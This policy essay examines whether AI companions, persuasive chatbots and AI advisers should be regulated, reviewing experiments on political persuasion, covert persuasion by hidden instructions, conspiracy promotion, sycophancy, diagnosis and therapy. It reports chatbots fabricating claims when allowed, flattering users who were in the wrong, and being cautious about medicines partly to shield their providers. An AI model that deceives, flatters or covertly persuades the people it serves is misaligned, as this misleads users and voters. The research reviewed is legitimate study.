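People often lose software they like, and nobody suggests that a company wrongs its users by redesigning a spreadsheet. Lange replies that a companion's user, unlike someone relying on a tool, has been led to expect the loyalty of a person. Games are harder to distinguish from companions. When Electronic Arts closed Pet Society in 2013, players who were still caring for their virtual pets protested. Few people would say that the law should have forced the company to keep the game going, or that it should force providers to run companions forever, and Lange doesn't ask for that. Requiring advance notice and a copy of the chats needs less justification, because these cost a provider much less.

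Users also know that a company runs their companion, and its terms of service usually allow changes. Lange compares a provider that relies on those terms to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and then points to a disclaimer. Users' expectations come from how the provider designed the conversation, and knowing the facts may not dispel them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. Feeling that a companion exists is different, though, from believing that a company will maintain it for life. A user who understood that the app might close and chose it anyway has a weaker complaint when it does. Notice can still be useful to her, just as the law can entitle a tenant to time to pack even though he knows that a lease can end.

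The most serious objection is that restrictions can end relationships that people value. A user can't argue with a legislature through her companion, just as she can't argue with the provider that way. If a state had banned erotic role-play in February 2023, Replika's users would have found their companions as cold as they did when the company removed it. Huntington says that regulation in this field would constrain companies instead of families. Companies would be the ones who had to obey, but users would still bear part of the loss. Lawmakers who restrict existing companions should therefore give users the same notice and time to adjust that they demand from providers.

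Even a notice requirement can do harm if it delays an urgent fix. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that it validated harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Under a rule requiring 30 days' notice before any change of personality, users would have had the flattering version for another month. The rule would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, and providers that used it would have to publish their reasons afterwards so that they couldn't pass off unpopular changes as safety fixes.

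A right to move a companion to another provider would reduce the original provider's power more directly, but only partly. A new system given the old chats could still respond differently, as Replika did after its update. If the provider also released the model, the user could run it at home, where no company could change it, even to fix it if it became dangerous.

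## Does AI's power to persuade justify limits on its use?

A persuasive system can change a stranger's opinion in about ten minutes, whereas a companion system's influence depends on attachment, which takes time to grow. Researchers have studied this kind of persuasion mostly in politics, where changing voters' minds also affects everyone who lives with the result. Their findings seem to conflict, since paid volunteers in experiments change their views a good deal, but people who met covert arguments while using a chatbot for their own purposes barely changed theirs. Even if the effects are large, a legislator has to decide what is wrong with them. A persuasive system might spread falsehoods, conceal its purpose or strengthen whoever controls it, and some people object simply to how well it persuades.

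### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on this scale still disagrees with the statement, so a ten-point effect does not mean that a tenth of people changed sides.

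Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points. Later training, which shapes how a model replies, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

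Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions raised it by up to 27%. A model told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than using no particular strategy.

Tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A law that stopped political chatbots from using personal data might protect privacy, but it would probably do little to make them less persuasive. But the British experiments tailored arguments only to people's stated attitudes and facts such as age and party, and a companion system has far more information about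 a user who has confided in it for a year.

The models that persuaded best also made the most checkable factual claims per conversation, a measure the researchers call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This link comes from comparing instructions and models, so something else that good persuaders do may explain part of it. It also has exceptions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave several models the same fact-heavy instruction in experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but in the first experiment it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

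The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the British experiments, a software check rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% under the fact-heavy instruction and 78% under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the experiments, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones.

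### Elections, debaters and fundraisers

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during three national campaigns. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of adverts tested in earlier elections. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters less. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

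Adverts are a weak comparison for conversational AI, because a 30-second video holds someone's attention for far less time than a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared AI with people who could also reply. The study included 18,978 conversations, mostly about British policy, and participants did not know whether a human or an AI was writing to them. The human debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

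| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours studying the AI | 4.1 |
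| The same 43, against a slowed AI | As above | 0.0 |

The AI normally answered in under a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show whether limiting only one would have the same effect.

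AI also outperformed professional canvassers in another experiment, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. These conversations took place by text, and a canvasser might do better on a doorstep.

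Most of these effects fade. When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, listeners received a new bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

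Changing someone's opinion may also require different methods from getting them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on causes such as nuclear disarmament. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. Of the eight strategies tested, giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures, though it still added 16 points. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among those who did. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight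 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion when the topic has to arise during ordinary chatbot use. They built a full chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged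 their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation an effect of about 21 points.

This is partly because 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never saw basic income mentioned. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see it, but after five weeks only a third had, so they added an economic news story and suggested questions to everyone's home page. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to jobs and money and were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

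Low exposure cannot be the whole explanation. Among people who received a covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. They were also asides in discussions of other topics, and someone asking for help with a budget may skim a remark about welfare policy to get to the figures.

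Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some people had encountered the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among those who had a natural opening for the argument in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, which is twice the overall figure but well below 0.36. The researchers chose this group after the experiment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

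An experiment gives a persuader the attention it would have to win in daily life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. A covert persuader also risks discovery. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

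A determined provider might still influence users more than Velez and colleagues did. They added one restrained instruction, whereas a provider could train a model to persuade, favour certain news sources or press harder just before an election. But people would usually be harder to sway in an election, because most voters have firmer views about candidates than about basic income. The field experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction has little effect on an average user over two months. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot how to vote, since they start the conversation and want an answer. Such requests made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

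### Does truth have an advantage?

If true claims persuaded much better than false ones, powerful persuaders would be less worrying, because they would persuade best when they were right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o, with safeguards, produced similar results. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed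 with their suspicions.

The truth had more effect on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When people later wrote imaginary social media posts, the arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to share far more than the arguments for it did. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But everyone received this correction immediately, and someone misled by a chatbot in daily life may never receive one.

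The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The effect of promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against it stayed at 11 points. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to promote the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it complied, it was less persuasive than before. It could still mislead by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. For example, a chatbot could mention that governments have seeded clouds, which is true, to make the reader suspicious of the white trails behind aircraft.

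In a final experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories, and when they did, between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and people's belief in it fell by 14 points. A provider can therefore give truth an advantage, but most of these providers had not done so.

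### Restricting falsehood

Listeners have difficulty protecting themselves from false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A voter who changes her mind because of invented crime figures has not weighed real reasons, and her vote affects other people as well as herself. This ground for restricting AI persuasion is therefore not purely paternalistic.

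A rule against falsehood would also do little to hinder honest persuaders. Requiring accuracy did not weaken the case against conspiracy theories, and fabrication did not make the model more persuasive on ordinary political issues. The accuracy requirement did weaken the case for conspiracy theories, because most of them are false and their defenders have few good facts to use, whereas both sides of a question such as the minimum wage have real evidence.

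A ban on false political claims would require a regulator to decide which claims are false. This would be difficult, because many political claims depend on disputed forecasts and some conspiracy theories have turned out to be true. It would also raise free speech problems. Researchers can use software to score thousands of claims and tolerate some mistakes in the average, but a company facing a fine would want each mistake corrected. The ban would also miss misleading arguments that contain only true statements.

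One reason to hold a campaign's chatbot to a higher standard than its candidate is that its conversations are private. Opponents and journalists can answer a candidate's public speech, but they would not know what to rebut if a chatbot made 37 claims to each of a million people. This supports regulating the provider's methods more than penalizing each false sentence. Rules could require a provider that offers a system for political persuasion to instruct it to be accurate, test how often it makes false claims and publish the results. Voters and rivals could then distinguish a system with 4% false claims from one with 80%.

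### Restricting concealment

A chatbot can conceal that it is a machine, that someone has paid for its arguments, or that it is arguing at all. Someone who knows that a campaign runs a chatbot can look up the other side's case or leave, but someone who thinks she is getting neutral help with her pension has no reason to do either. If covert persuasion is wrong for this reason, it is wrong even when it fails, so the small effect in the field experiment does not show that it is acceptable.

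Small effects could also add up. Suppose 20 million voters use a chatbot whose provider has secretly instructed it to favour one candidate, and the instruction changes the vote of one user in 1,000. That effect would be a tenth of the uncertain 1-point estimate for basic income, but it would change 20,000 votes, enough to decide some elections.

Many people object to AI-mediated political outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described a planned campaign conversation to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. They varied whether a human or an AI would conduct it and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. Participants rated the threat to their freedom higher when the aim was persuasion, by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain. They also rated AI outreach less acceptable than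 human outreach, by more than half a point in both countries. Yet the use of AI did not make them less willing to take part. Participants judged only a description, and some might have felt differently after a pleasant conversation.

Disclosure will probably not make persuasion much weaker. Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and their views still shifted. People in the open conversation about basic income readily recognised the attempt to persuade them, yet the conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert arguments. The purpose of disclosure must therefore be to let people choose whether to listen, which a law could achieve even if it changed no votes.

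Some critics would reply that human persuaders, such as a friend who praises a candidate over dinner, rarely announce their aims. Providers could not follow a duty to disclose every bias, since a model may lean towards one party because of its training data, without anyone intending it. A duty to disclose instructions or payments to favour a candidate, party or policy would be much clearer, because the provider knows about them. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers. A provider could evade such tests by targeting certain users, so auditors would also need to see the instructions.

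### Unequal persuasive power

Suppose a campaign's chatbot is accurate and says who runs it. The campaign's opponents may still complain that they cannot afford one as good. They object to a contest in which influence may depend on money or on a provider's favour, and they can do so without claiming that any listener was wronged.

AI persuasion could widen or narrow the advantage of richer campaigns. Simon cites an estimate that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $10 million, a campaign could persuade 100,000 voters by traditional methods or between about 133,000 and 208,000 with AI. If only the richer side had the technology, its lead would grow. But if only the poorer side had it, a campaign with $5 million could persuade up to about 104,000 voters, roughly matching a rival that spent $10 million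 on traditional methods. Since training made a small open model as persuasive as a leading one of its time, rich campaigns may not keep the technology to themselves for long. A ban on persuasive chatbots would protect campaigns that can already pay for adverts and canvassers. Spending limits would address unequal budgets more directly, whichever tools a campaign used.

Competition does less to limit a provider's own power. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides had equal access to the best systems, the companies supplying them could decide which positions their models will argue for. A provider whose model writes readily for one party but refuses to write for its rival could tilt a contest without any false or hidden claims. A law could require any provider that serves political campaigns to serve lawful opponents on the same terms.

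A company might object that this duty would force it to help causes it finds repugnant. It could avoid the duty by serving no campaigns, but small charities and local activists would then also lose inexpensive help making their case. The duty would also not cover a provider that uses its chatbot to promote its own interests, for example by arguing against AI regulation. Disclosure suits that case better because an opponent has no practical way to buy equal time inside the provider's product.

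### Can persuasion be wrong simply because it works?

Suppose a children's charity openly runs a chatbot that tells a man exactly what his money would buy. Every figure is correct, and rival charities have equally good chatbots. The man gives £20, whereas a human fundraiser would have persuaded him to give £5. Anyone who wants to restrict this chatbot can object only to how effective it is.

One reply is that giving people good reasons wrongs no one. The man now knows more and could have refused. A law against the chatbot would keep relevant facts from him because they might change his mind, which treats him as unfit to hear them. It would also be strange to silence a persuasive advocate while letting a less persuasive one present the same facts.

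That reply assumes that the reasons themselves persuade him. In the experiments with debaters, a conversation lasted about 14 minutes, so 37 claims meant between two and three a minute, too many for most people to check. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners may have taken a large number of facts as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. But a longer list may also contain the one fact that matters to a particular listener, and the researchers could not tell these explanations apart. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did.

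More troubling, the same method works for opposite conclusions. Chatbots moved voters towards Harris and towards Trump, and raised and lowered belief in the same kinds of conspiracy theory. Someone who hears only one of these chatbots may end up believing whatever its owner chose. Someone who hears only one barrister faces a similar risk, and courts address it by hearing the other side rather than by limiting how persuasive barristers can be. Persuasive systems could likewise be required to give the best opposing arguments when a user asks for them.

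The experiments suggest that making a chatbot write as slowly and briefly as a person would directly reduce its persuasiveness. On the debaters' issues, this cut its effect by about 4 points out of 14. A law requiring it would hinder a chatbot that corrects a vaccine myth as much as one that spreads it. It might also do little about petitions and donations, since information was not what got people to sign.

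An AI system's power to persuade is a better reason to worry about false or hidden arguments than about honest and open ones, because a lie does more damage when it persuades more people. Legislators could therefore set stricter duties of accuracy and disclosure for systems that hold long political conversations with large numbers of people. They should judge a system's influence by how many people it reaches in ordinary use as well as by how well it persuades in experiments, so that they don't focus on persuasive systems that few people use.

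## When should AI advice be restricted?

In most countries, anyone may argue about politics, but only certain licensed professionals may prescribe antibiotics. Lawyers, psychologists and many financial advisers also need permission from a public body before they take clients. AI advice systems answer many of the same questions without a licence. Whether the law should restrict these systems depends partly on why it restricts human advisers.

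### Why human advisers need licences

Economists call expert advice a credence good because clients cannot easily judge its quality even after they have paid for it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, point out that this lets experts sell clients treatment they don't need. A patient who recovers after a course of antibiotics cannot tell whether she would have recovered without it. She therefore can't identify and leave a bad doctor as she would a bad restaurant, so licensing relies on an examiner to judge doctors for her.

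Clients' inability to judge advice would not by itself justify restricting it, since nobody can judge an astrologer's work either and few governments license astrologers. People can also lose their lives, savings or liberty through errors in medicine and law. Advisers may have conflicts of interest, as when a surgeon earns more by operating than by waiting. Finally, someone must answer for mistakes, as when a reckless doctor loses her right to practise or her patients sue.

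Licensing also reduces the number of advisers and raises their fees, because it requires years of training, so some clients go without advice. This may be why the law leaves most advice unregulated. For example, a friend may tell a woman to leave her husband. That advice could matter more to her than any prescription, but no exam could establish who is qualified to give it, and the friend usually earns nothing from it.

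Clients' ignorance is as strong a ground for restricting AI as for restricting human advisers, because a fluent answer looks the same whether it is right or wrong. How serious an error is depends on the question, and whether the provider has a conflict of interest depends on how it earns money. An AI system's competence is in one way easier to check than a person's, since an examiner can test the system on thousands of cases in a day. But a fault in a popular model reaches everyone who asks a similar question, while a bad doctor harms only her own patients. Accountability is the hardest of these considerations to apply to AI. A provider can pay damages, but it may tell users that its answers are not professional advice, and no individual risks a career on each reply.

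### Can AI match a doctor?

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). In this system, several simulated doctors propose, debate and check diagnoses. The main test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, explains that the human or AI being tested asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model with the case file supplies the answers.

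MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. Doctors who could use textbooks and the internet were right in 36%, and doctors without such help in 22%, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists, but hospitals normally give the hardest cases to specialists or a team. This matters less for the emergency cases, which generalists often see first.

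Simulated cases leave out much of what makes medicine difficult. A language model playing a patient from a complete file answers every question clearly, but a real patient may forget a drug, hide how much he drinks or describe chest pain as indigestion. A doctor in the room can also notice grey skin or press on an abdomen. Cases that journals publish for their difficulty have another drawback, since every patient in them is ill. Suppose 1,000 people ask about headaches and one has a tumour. A system that finds the tumour but wrongly suspects tumours in 5% of the others would send about 50 healthy people for scans, and a test that includes only sick people could not measure this.

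In another *Science* study, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients*, 2026). However, the model worked from medical records, so somebody had already examined the patients and written down what mattered. Microsoft has since begun a study of MAI-DxO with actual patients at Beth Israel.

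Lack of diagnostic skill is therefore a weak reason to keep the best AI systems out of medicine. But regulators still have reason to test consumer products the way people use them, with a worried person typing at home and no clinician to prepare the case file.

### When patients ask a chatbot first

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when patients take a chatbot's advice to a doctor. They ran the experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, where a consultation lasts about nine minutes. They gave chatbot access before the visit to a randomly chosen half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors, and compared 11,666 completed visits.

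Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. Access still reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If access changed care only for patients who used the chatbot, using it reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17).

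The chat logs suggest an explanation. The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions. It also tended to bring up these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies. When the researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all six recommended tests much more freely than medicines.

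It is hard to tell whether the patients benefited. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer antibiotics may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Total spending did not change significantly. In a survey after the visit, patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied, found conversation with the doctor less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Doctors found these patients clearer about their symptoms but less compliant. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower among those with access, so the evidence of dissatisfaction is weaker than the evidence on prescriptions. A visit that annoys both patient and doctor might also still benefit the patient, for example if the patient talks the doctor out of a needless antibiotic.

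Patients may feel differently about a chatbot after a medical visit than they did before it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Some used a plain chatbot, and others used one of two versions that took them through set steps to prepare for an appointment. People with the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians found all the versions similarly safe. But the participants answered straight after the conversation, before seeing a doctor.

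In Sichuan, a chatbot changed what was prescribed even though a licensed doctor made every prescribing decision. A law that requires a professional's approval therefore limits an advice system's influence but doesn't remove it.

### Do people follow personal advice, and does it help?

Most advice about jobs, habits and relationships has never needed a licence. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do with such advice when it comes from AI. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss hobbies.

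Two to three weeks after talking with the chatbot, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. For very serious problems, 62% followed the advice, a lower share than for moderate ones. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

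The advice did not improve well-being more than talking about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, and there was no sign that the advice changed this rate.

Advice has purposes other than improving well-being, though. A man who has a mole checked because a chatbot told him to may feel no happier three weeks later but may still have avoided cancer. The trial also lacked a group that had no conversation, so it cannot show whether AI advice is better than none. Participants reported their own behaviour and may have made it sound better than it was.

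Harmful advice was rare in a study by Luettgau and colleagues. They used software to catch dangerous replies before participants saw them, and without it 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. That is reassuring about everyday questions put to GPT-4o in a single session, but it provides little evidence about people in crisis or months of use.

Other evidence suggests that people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People may also struggle to act on advice for more than a day or two. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial of a chatbot that discussed people's meals with them and offered nutritional counselling. The chatbot had little or no effect on what they ate or how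 they felt.

Bad advice is more dangerous when people are willing to act on it, but their willingness isn't evidence that the advice is bad. These trials give legislators no reason to require a licence for AI advice on ordinary personal questions, since friends can give such advice without one.

### Advice that flatters

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots tell users when they are in the wrong, as a friend might. Across 11 models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

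Eight hundred Americans each described a real conflict of their own to one of two chatbots. One chatbot endorsed their actions and the other didn't. On a seven-point scale, users of the flattering chatbot ended about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. When people wrote to the other person in a dispute, half apologised or admitted fault after flattering replies, compared with three-quarters after non-flattering ones.

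Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, the researchers also had only one side of each quarrel. A woman whose partner bullies her may be right to feel wronged, and a chatbot that pressed everyone to apologise would give her bad advice. The findings are evidence against automatic approval, but they don't show that more apologies are always better.

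Telling users that the adviser is a machine would probably not protect them from flattery. In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from AI. Readers trusted the reply less when told it came from AI, but flattery affected their judgement just as much.

Because users prefer flattering replies, the researchers doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and they propose that regulators require an audit of sycophancy before release. The auditor could test each model on disputes in which almost everyone agrees who was wrong, and publish how often it takes the user's side. Providers might train their models to pass the test without improving them much elsewhere, so the auditor would need new cases each time. The rule would restrict users very little, since anyone who wants encouragement could still knowingly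 ask for it.

### Who gains from the answer?

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it places ads below ChatGPT's answers, and the potential for harm is greatest where users can't see what an answer costs them. Suppose a woman asks how to invest £10,000 for 30 years. At 5% a year it would grow to about £43,200, but only to about £37,500 in a similar fund with fees half a percentage point higher. She may never notice the missing £5,700, and the fund's owner would gladly pay to advertise to her when she asks.

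Letting advertisers pay to change an AI system's answer is a bigger problem than showing an ad below an unaffected answer. A law could forbid such payments, and auditors could check compliance by asking the same questions with and without a paying advertiser. The law could also ban ads in conversations about illness, debt or distress, where people are least able to compare options. That would reduce the ad revenue that funds free access, but by less than a general ban on ads.

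Providers also have a less visible interest in avoiding blame. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's published April 2025 guidelines for its models included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims. They think such concerns partly explain why the chatbot is cautious about medicines but readily recommends tests. A company may be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, but hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary blood test, whose cost falls on the patient or the health system.

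Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, one of the scholars in The Regulatory Review's survey, wants courts to apply product liability to chatbots, which would let injured users sue providers over bad advice. But broader liability could also make chatbots more defensive, so that they send people to a doctor for minor symptoms. A regulator that audits advice can count both needless referrals and dangerous reassurance, which courts rarely have occasion to do.

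### Therapy by chatbot

Therapy is a harder case than diagnosis or everyday advice because clients are often in distress and errors may take weeks to appear. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the others were on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by about six points for Therabot users and by less than three for those on the waiting list.

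The benefit is substantial, but people on the waiting list knew they were getting no treatment, so the chatbot users' hope of improving may explain some of it. Staff also monitored the chatbot's messages and contacted participants when something went wrong. The trial is good evidence that a specially designed chatbot can help under supervision, but weak evidence that an unsupervised general-purpose one can. The trial of Flourish, which found no effect on depression or anxiety among mostly healthy students, suggests that results also depend on who uses the app.

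Carolyn Wheeler, another author in The Regulatory Review's survey, proposes that the US Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices. Providers would have to show that their products are safe and effective, and Wheeler also expects common standards to reduce misleading labels. The proposal suits a product like Therabot, whose makers can run a trial. It would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, which people use for therapy although its provider sells it for general use. Frequent updates also make regulation difficult, because trial results for one version may not hold for the next.

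Chinmayi Sharma would instead license AI engineers and subject them to ethical standards and malpractice claims like those doctors face. Engineers would then risk losing their careers over bad work. But an engineer who helped train a model cannot foresee what it will tell a particular patient, and a large team shares the work, so it would be hard to assign blame for one bad reply.

### Illinois and Utah

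Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

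Utah has let AI take over a medical task in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after prescriptions are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

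Illinois assumes that only a licensed person can be trusted with therapy, so a chatbot with trial results like Therabot's would have no route to approval. Utah, by contrast, lets a system earn wider permission through its record, and a longer record is stronger evidence. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a drug that can stop the heart.

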